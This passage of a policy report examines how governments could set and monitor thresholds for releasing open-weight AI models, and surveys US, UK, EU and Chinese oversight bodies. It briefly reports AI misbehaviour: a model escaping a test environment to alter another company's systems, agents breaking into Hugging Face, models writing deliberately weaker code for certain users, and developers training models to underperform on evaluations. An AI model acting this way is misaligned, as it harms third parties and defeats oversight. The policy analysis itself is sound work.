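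A review also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if officials miss it. If a developer plans to publish weights on Friday and the review ends the following month, doing nothing amounts to approval. The government should decide before a threshold is first crossed whether to ask the developer to wait or to accept the risk and prepare defences. Officials who decide not to act should also have to publish their reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a considered decision from neglect.

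### Single and combined indicators

Indicators often give different results. In 2026, Epoch AI found open models four months behind on its general capability index and six to seven months behind on its cyber version. Under a rule that started a review when the lag fell to five months, only the general index would have triggered one.

An agency can raise the alarm when any indicator crosses its threshold, or only when all of them do. With two independent indicators as accurate as the test above, the results are:

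| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 23% |
| Both | 81% | 4% | 69% |

The "either" rule becomes unworkable as more indicators are added. With ten such indicators, 89% of harmless releases would set off at least one. A programme that keeps adding indicators without tightening their thresholds will eventually flag almost every model.

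How to combine indicators depends on how they relate to the harm. Somebody who wants to make a weapon needs both the knowledge and the materials, so those two indicators should be considered together, as in NTIA's grid. Hacking and biological weapons are separate dangers, and a model that enables either deserves attention even if it is useless for the other. A sensible programme would therefore assess the obstacles to each harm together and issue a warning when any one harm reaches its threshold.

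Regulators can also combine compute with other evidence. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The paper argues that the European Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, because the law also lets the Commission consider other properties, including types of data such as biological sequences. That power would let a regulator cover risky models that fall below a compute threshold, although companies would find it harder to predict when the regulator will use it.

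### Thresholds for each release and for the total

A per-release threshold compares each new model with the best one already available. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A government that reacted only to jumps of at least 10 points would not respond to Kimi K3, and could also miss two further increases of 8 points. The best open model would then score 24 points above GLM-5.2, though no single release had crossed the threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether such cumulative trends have changed what the threshold should be.

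A cumulative threshold measures change from a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of June 2026, so it catches gradual increases. However, it holds whichever developer crosses the threshold responsible, though that developer's model may add very little and several earlier models may be almost as dangerous. Restricting that release would do little good and would reward the developers that published earlier.

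The two kinds of threshold therefore suit different decisions. A large jump in one release is a reason to examine that model before its weights are public. A large cumulative rise is better evidence that society needs stronger defences, or that the threshold for the next release should be lower. An agency needs both thresholds, and should report the latest change and the total change together.

### How developers can stay under a line

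Once a threshold has consequences, developers have a reason to stay below it. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training*, identified four ways to build a very capable model without exceeding a limit on training compute. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or give the finished model more compute when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, and notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute.

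Developers do all these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so doing them is not evidence of evasion. For example, there is no sign that DeepSeek chose V4 Pro's size with the EU's threshold in mind. An agency could look for gaming across many models. If an unusual number cluster just below a threshold, with few just above it, the threshold is probably influencing how developers build or report their models.

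Developers could game capability thresholds in other ways. They usually want high test scores, but one that fears a restriction could submit a weakened version, choose poor settings, or train the model to do badly on known hacking tests. It could also publish a modest model first and then, a month later, the training material that makes it dangerous. The agency could catch this by testing the two together, but only if it treats later additions as part of the release.

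Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameters, unless it is specifically excluded. This would close some of the gaps in a compute rule. For capability rules, the best protection is private tests that change regularly, along with tests of the weights that people can actually download. Private tests make the rule somewhat less predictable, because a developer can't check in advance whether its model will pass a test it has never seen. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of task and the passing score, but not the tasks themselves.

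Governments can game thresholds as well. An administration that wants its country to lead in open models could set a threshold no model will reach, and one that dislikes a foreign developer could choose tests on which that developer's models do badly. Committing to the tests and threshold values before seeing the results makes both harder.

### Ending an alarm

When a model's score is close to the threshold, chance alone can move it from one side to the other. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true success rate is 49%, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The model would score at least 50% in more than a third of tests. If each result above the threshold started a restriction and each result below it ended one, the policy would keep changing even though the model had not. A simple remedy is to raise the alarm at 50% and consider ending it only after the model scores below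 45% on two separate tests.

A released model rarely becomes less capable, so a falling score usually means that the earlier or later test was wrong. Danger falls mostly because of changes outside the model. Software makers may have fixed the flaws that it could exploit, or the government may have tightened control of a hazardous material. In NTIA's grid, moving a supplier from light to heavy regulation changes the cell for people with a master's degree from "models or materials" to "do nothing", but restricting models remains an option if less educated people could also make the weapon. Tse and colleagues also accept that better collective defences could justify higher capability thresholds for open models.

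An alarm can also end because other open models have gained the same dangerous ability. If five of them have it, restricting the original model achieves little, and that model's marginal risk falls towards zero. The agency may be right to lift the restriction, even though the danger to the public has grown. It should record whether it ended the alarm because the danger to the public fell or because the restriction stopped helping, since a count of lifted alarms would otherwise make both look like progress.

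Restrictions also need an end date. If each one expires after a year unless officials renew it with current evidence, a restriction based on a false alarm can't last indefinitely just because nobody wants to take responsibility for cancelling it. But it is hard to gather evidence that a restricted model is harmless, because few people can study or use it. NTIA suggested giving researchers controlled access where the government has too little information. Testers could then keep measuring the model during the restriction, and officials could base renewal on new evidence rather than the original alarm.

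## Policy responses and the evidence each one needs

When an indicator crosses its threshold, a government can respond in ways that range from compulsory tests to public funding for more open models, and each response needs different evidence. Some responses work only before a developer publishes the weights. After that, a government has to rely mostly on platforms, suppliers and the people who fix software.

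| Response | Evidence that would justify it | When it works | What it needs in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test before release | Open models are close to a dangerous capability | Before release | An act of Congress |
| Staged release | Defenders could use a delay to reduce the danger | Before release | Nothing if voluntary |
| Limits on hosting platforms and inference providers | Offenders depend on easy downloads or hosted access | Partly after release | An act of Congress, or sanctions on a developer |
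| Export controls | Rivals gain dangerous abilities through chips or unpublished weights | Before release | Existing export law |
| Licensing | Worst-case tests show a large marginal risk | Before release | An act of Congress that survives a First Amendment challenge |
| Controls on physical materials | A model helps people use materials that suppliers sell freely | Before and after | Rules for suppliers |
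| Stronger cyber defence | Models produce attacks faster than users install fixes | Before and after | Mostly funding and purchasing rules |
| Public support for open models | Users would lose large benefits or depend on a foreign supplier | Before and after | Funding, and in one proposal a change to antitrust law |

### Duties to test and licences to publish

A testing duty requires developers to have their models evaluated before release. A licensing system also requires them to get the government's permission to publish. Testing is much less burdensome than a ban, so signs that open models are approaching a dangerous capability would be enough to justify requiring it. Tse and colleagues would give a model that surpasses the best closed models the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, and one well below them a simplified evaluation. A regulator could use the lag between open and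 closed models to decide how much testing to require.

The EU already imposes duties of this kind. Its AI Act excuses developers of freely licensed open-weight models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 that set up voluntary testing expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Compulsory testing would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

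MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants Congress to pass a law that treats open and closed models alike. He objects that the government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves open models out. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 needs.

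Testers can remove an open model's safeguards first and measure the worst case. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since a closed provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or ban the customer.

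MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail the review, which would turn the testing duty into a licensing system. A ban needs much stronger evidence than a single alarm. Independent testers would have to show that the modified model poses a large marginal risk.

### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained this ability by letting the model practise in controlled environments. Selected security partners got access first. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, write that broader access and an API followed, and that the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

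IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the GLM-5.3 weights came out about two weeks after the announcement, as promised. Their custom licence requires some companies that host the model for customers to undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set amount. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

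A delay helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model can find. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Suppose it takes 30 days to fix half of such flaws, and another 30 days to fix half of those that remain. The share fixed after t days is then

1 − 2^(−t/30)

That is about 28% after two weeks and 88% after 90 days. The length of a delay should depend on the actual speed of repair, which varies widely. A company can update its website within hours, while a hospital may run the same device for years.

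Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the evaluations had finished, so it probably expected them to change the safeguards, not the decision to release. The safeguards do not seem very strong, because Irregular later found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks. A government that wanted staged release to do more could ask developers to say in advance which results would extend the delay, and to report how many flaws had been fixed by the end of it. A compulsory delay would raise many of the same legal questions as a licensing system.

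### Hosting platforms and inference providers

Once weights are public, a government can still order platforms to remove them and cloud companies to stop running them. MacCarthy argues that attackers would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares this with bans on guns and on sexual images of children, which governments consider worthwhile even though some people evade them. He also quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate users because published weights spread around the world in minutes.

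Restrictions on platforms and hosts would hamper the use of large models far more than the use of small ones. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery. Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, and most people would still need a host to run them. A 13.5-gigabyte model that runs on a home graphics card would download in about 18 minutes on the same connection.

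The most useful indicator would be the share of known offenders who relied on a host. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated used DeepSeek's own API, although he could have downloaded the model. Requiring hosts to screen for abuse would catch many offenders if most of them do the same, but it would burden ordinary customers and achieve little if most run models privately.

A government could also study what happens after a platform removes a model, by counting the copies that appear elsewhere and checking whether reports of abuse fall. This would help show whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily, a question R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises. Even if removal only makes the capability harder to use, that has some value against casual offenders. Licence terms alone are unlikely to achieve as much. Özcan and colleagues point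 to allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

### What export controls can reach

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, applied them to model weights for the first time. Its rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to send these weights to any other country, or to transfer them within one, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

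The rule did not cover open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this as a broad exclusion that left most open development outside the controls. But American export law generally does not apply to information that is already public, and there are practical reasons for this, since there is no shipment to stop or buyer to check when anyone can download a file. Oddly, the exclusion meant that a company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a single foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

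A stricter rule could require developers to get a licence before they first publish a model's weights, since posting weights online makes them available abroad. The rule would cover American developers but not a Chinese company that publishes its own model, because downloading that model in the United States is an import.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. His opening example shows how much power governments have over hosted models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide,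 which nobody could do with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

Governments can also restrict access to chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and wants tighter controls and action against smuggling. The relevant indicators are how much computing power foreign developers have and how many chips reach them illegally. The largest training runs of Chinese models have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This suggests that computing power is scarce in China. But DeepSeek V4 Pro reached roughly the level of GPT-5 with probably less than half that many operations, so chip controls can delay a dangerous capability without preventing it.

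The US government can also act against a developer. Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with the company. Adding it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations, would mainly limit what others can export to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened both measures in July 2026 against Chinese firms that copy American models. Neither would remove weights that people already have, but either could make the company's next model harder to build or sell.

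### China's proposed controls on weights

The Chinese government has more power over the best open models of 2026 than the US government does, because their developers are in China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they must have found the risk acceptable. But in the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public release.

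On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The draft would ban all exports of AI with powerful hacking abilities, including high success rates at writing and running malicious code, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

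Like the American rule, the draft exempts weights that are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that new open releases could get licences automatically. Colville asks whether this will only add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open models. The answer probably depends on how often officials refuse an "automatic" licence.

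The ministries also told exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately, while the draft was still open for public comment. ChinaTalk sees this as a way to collect better data before deciding what to license. This kind of monitoring depends on companies to supply the evidence.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, with implications for other countries' AI sovereignty. If that shift happens, a foreign government that relies on Chinese models will have less need to restrict new ones and more need to find a replacement. It should therefore track the licences China grants and refuses, as well as the models that appear.

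### Whether licensing weights would restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online without an export licence, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because a training process produces them and nobody can read them as an explanation. But researchers study them, and some developers publish them as part of sharing their work.

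Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not its ideas. To justify such a rule, the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would materially reduce them, a test the Supreme Court stated in a 1994 case about cable television.

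A monitoring programme could supply much of that evidence. Worst-case tests with proper baselines help show whether the harm is real, and studies of how copies spread help show whether a restriction would reduce it. Some indicators would be a poor basis for refusing a licence. CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but a court would probably be much more sceptical of a ban based on political statements in a model's output than of one based on its ability to write exploits.

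Vagle thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even while it remains unsettled whether the First Amendment applies. These protections could follow a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling, and bear the burden of proof. Under similar rules, an agency that licensed weights could not delay a release for months while it looked for evidence, so it would need to have its tests ready before receiving an application.

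### Materials, repairs and other defences

Controls on physical materials make dangerous knowledge harder to act on, whichever model it came from. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each request against the sequences of dangerous organisms. A government can find out whether such checks work by placing test orders and counting how many suppliers fill them. If many do, the government has good reason to tighten the rules, even if it is unsure how much AI adds to the danger.

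Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build. If the materials are as easy to get as he thinks, controlling them will not help much, and the case for acting before release is stronger. Experts could test part of his claim by listing every step towards a particular weapon and checking which steps need something that suppliers could restrict.

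In cybersecurity, governments can pay for repairs to widely used software, set deadlines for installing fixes on public systems, and give defenders access to strong models. The indicator to track is how long a model takes to build an attack from a published fix, compared with how long users take to install that fix. GLM-5.3 has already built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. This supports faster updates, whatever a government decides about the next model release.

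Open models are sometimes part of the defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A restriction on open models would have made that work harder. But a closed developer could also meet this need by giving vetted defenders a strong model that would not refuse such requests. Governments could measure how often closed models block defenders' requests and how long developers take to approve access.

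### Public support for open models

Supporting open models can make sense if users gain a lot from them or depend too heavily on one foreign supplier. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for support because of dependence. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. It also cites tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users. When the consulting firm Booz Allen told four Chinese coding models that the user worked for the US government, three wrote less secure code. The findings support caution in public purchasing, but they do not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

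The institute proposes giving American AI companies the relief from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, companies that accept it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Users could then plan around the next release, which they can't do when American companies publish weights only occasionally.

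The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute thinks a narrow range of models meets these conditions, and a monitoring programme could check whether it does. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is 50 and the best Chinese open model scores 40. An American model that scored 45 would outperform it and stay below the threshold. If the Chinese model reached 55, no American model could do both. Officials might still approve a release because it would add little to the existing danger, but the schedule should not force them to.

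### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became public in July 2026, when some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By the end of the month, the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

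The signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness lets more people find and repair flaws, that closed models create single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They ask the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, to support shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

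Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks a ban on their use by American businesses would not address the danger, because criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses and a hostile government can use a model it never publishes. He wants chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says the question should be settled by testing.

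Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells closed models. Both oppose a general ban and want more evaluation, but they differ on what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories would leave models unrestricted until harm is demonstrated, whereas Amodei would require capable models to go through tests first. MacCarthy goes further than either and proposes banning models that fail.

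### Disagreements that monitoring could settle

More evidence could largely settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. After a capable release, an agency could compare the number of serious flaws that defenders repair with the number that attackers exploit, and how quickly each side acts. It would need separate figures for large companies and small organisations, because small organisations may face the attacks without having the extra defence. In biology, waiting for real cases is unacceptable, so the evidence would have to come from tests and laboratory trials, which leave more room for disagreement.

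Governments could also learn how much a removal order reduces access and how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot denied it. Access logs and payment records could help resolve the dispute. The signatories' warning that restrictions drive innovation overseas is harder to test in advance, though a government could watch where developers move after another country tightens its rules.

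Other disagreements are about values. Two officials can accept the same estimate of a small chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether cheaper AI for millions of people justifies that risk. They can also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, or whether American leadership in open models is worth taking risks for. Officials can use indicators to identify the downsides of each choice, but not to decide how much weight those downsides deserve.

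Enforcement is a separate problem, because a government may know that a foreign model is dangerous but have no authority over its developer. MacCarthy would make safety reviews a condition of access to the American market. That could influence Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud, but not a developer that gives its weights away and wants no American customers. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has its own reasons to want it. Beijing's draft ban on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities suggests that the two governments may also share some concerns about cyberattacks.

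## Who does the monitoring and what they can demand

Anyone can test an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. A government needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it to see a model before publication, inspect its training data or test a closed model without its safeguards. The American and British institutes depend on cooperation. The European Union and China have legal powers, but neither set of powers is well suited to models that anyone can download for free.

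| Body | Task | Legal power over developers | Access before release | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Test models and write guidance on measurement | None | By agreement with American developers | Detailed reports on Chinese open models |
| Officials running the White House framework (US) | Review closed frontier models for hacking ability | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing by 10 September 2026 |
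| UK AISI | Test frontier models and study their risks | None | By agreement, though the White House wants to review American models first | Research and comparisons of models |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information, run tests and seek fines | Early notice of the largest models | Guidance, and a list of models with systemic risk |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, with the standards committee TC260 | Register public AI services and set standards | Can keep a service off the Chinese market | Before a service opens to the Chinese public | Standards, and the names of registered services |

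### Testing with and without the developer's help

CAISI needed only the downloadable weights from DeepSeek to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It ran the model on cloud servers that DeepSeek did not control, so the company could not see CAISI's private test questions.

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot opened the model to users 11 days before its deadline for publishing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results in between. Without the weights, they could not modify the model to look for its worst-case capability. A developer that sells access before publishing the weights gives every government a short time to test the model, but only in its unmodified form.

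The institutes needed more help with the closed models they compared with Kimi K3. They tested American models with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so the developers presumably arranged it. This access matters for release policy because closed models are the leading indicator of what open ones will be able to do. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, CAISI could still measure what GLM-5.3 can do today. But it would know much less about what open models will be able to do in six months, because a closed model with its safeguards on may refuse a hacking task it is capable of.

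Releasing a model's weights doesn't give testers access to its training data. If a developer claims to have removed papers on dangerous viruses before training, testers can question the model and try to train the knowledge back in, but they can't check the claim itself unless the developer shows them the data.

### CAISI's agreements with companies

CAISI is part of NIST, which develops standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). At the time, some officials wanted to go further and give the government first access to new models, but no power to block them.

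Government purchasing gives CAISI some indirect leverage. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. This gives companies that want federal customers a reason to accept tests, but it doesn't affect developers that give their weights away and have no sale to lose.

### The White House framework and open models

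In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release. His staff finished the framework in August and showed it to companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a log of everyone who did. Officials from across the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge. The framework leaves out open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release.

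The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that week that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wants to support American versions of it. He also said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The risk that rules will quickly become obsolete is a reason to avoid slow regulation of any model, but it does not explain why a flexible, voluntary programme should leave out open ones.

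This programme is meant to measure a model's hacking ability, which remains after a user removes the safeguards. That is a reason to doubt Tech Brew's suggestion that a safety review would be ineffective because anyone can strip them from a downloaded model.

A better explanation is that the programme depends on trust between the government and developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This would explain the exclusion of Chinese models but not of American ones. MacCarthy points out that the programme also excludes open models from Meta and the startup Reflection AI. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models.

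The exclusion is compatible with CAISI's tests of those models, because the framework arranges access to unreleased models by consent, while CAISI mostly tests Chinese models that anyone can already use. CAISI updated its Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, eight days after the White House meeting. Moonshot and Z.ai would probably not have given the US government their unreleased models anyway, so the exclusion makes little difference there. It matters more for American developers that might have agreed. Meta, for example, plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and the government could have asked for 30 days of access first. Fortune (2026) reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

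The administration may still change this. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Wired reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include open models once they matched leading closed systems such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) describes the same plan. The Russian technology site iXBT, summarising Wired's report, noted that the government had published neither the revised text nor the qualifying score.

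The effect of such a rule would depend on whether "the leading level" is fixed. If officials keep it at the level Mythos had reached by August 2026, open models will probably reach it within months. If the level rises with every new closed model, an open model that always trails by six months will never reach it, however dangerous that model becomes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not tell which version the officials had in mind or whether they had adopted it.

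On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a separate accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is also voluntary, so it gives no agency the right to test a model. The White House's review framework may be voluntary in name only, as MacCarthy argued in August, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. An export-control order in June supports his argument, since it led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. But the threat is much less effective against a foreign developer whose weights are already public than against an American company with products to sell.

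### Bills that would create a right to test

Some members of Congress want to require developers to cooperate with monitoring rather than rely on their consent. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for the monitoring. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

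The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, so an agency could not delay a release indefinitely. If the NSA found a problem a week late, the developer could still correct it in a closed model, but for an open model the finding could only help defenders prepare.

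The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, so it could decide whether open models are covered. Either way, it would be hard to get Chinese developers to take part. Moonshot is unlikely to give unreleased weights to an American intelligence agency, and under China's draft export rules it might need a licence to do so.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would rely on them much more. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report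 it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. The risk would have to involve over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

This procedure suits closed models better than open ones. Unless the developer had to wait for the evaluator's report and the judge's decision, it could publish the weights first. The word "imminent" could also cause trouble, because a published model might first help someone build a weapon two years later, after others had improved it, and a judge could reasonably find that this risk was not imminent on the day of release.

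Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking that bill in November to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other models. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed having NIST set safety standards and requiring developers to give qualified testers the access they need, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

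### UK AISI's dependence on goodwill

UK AISI is part of the British government's technology department. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it relies on developers to let it test unreleased models voluntarily. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that AISI's "trusted relationships" gave it access to models that represent large jumps in capability. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But he acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

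Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government said that AISI was still working closely with the United States and both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

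The request need not end AISI's pre-release access, but the British government no longer controls the timing. If an American review takes 30 days and the company launches the model two weeks later, AISI could have those two weeks, but it gets no time if the company launches as soon as the review ends.

A British law would solve only part of this. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but that would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to American organisations. If American export law forbade a company from sending a model to London, the company would probably obey the American law.

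AISI can still download GLM-5.3 and test it as freely as CAISI can. But its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks depends on testing both kinds. Without timely access to the most capable closed models, AISI would learn of new capabilities later and have less time to warn that open models were likely to follow. The British government could also end up with better access to the best Chinese models than to the best American ones.

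### The EU's powers over open models

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open models are exempt from these duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

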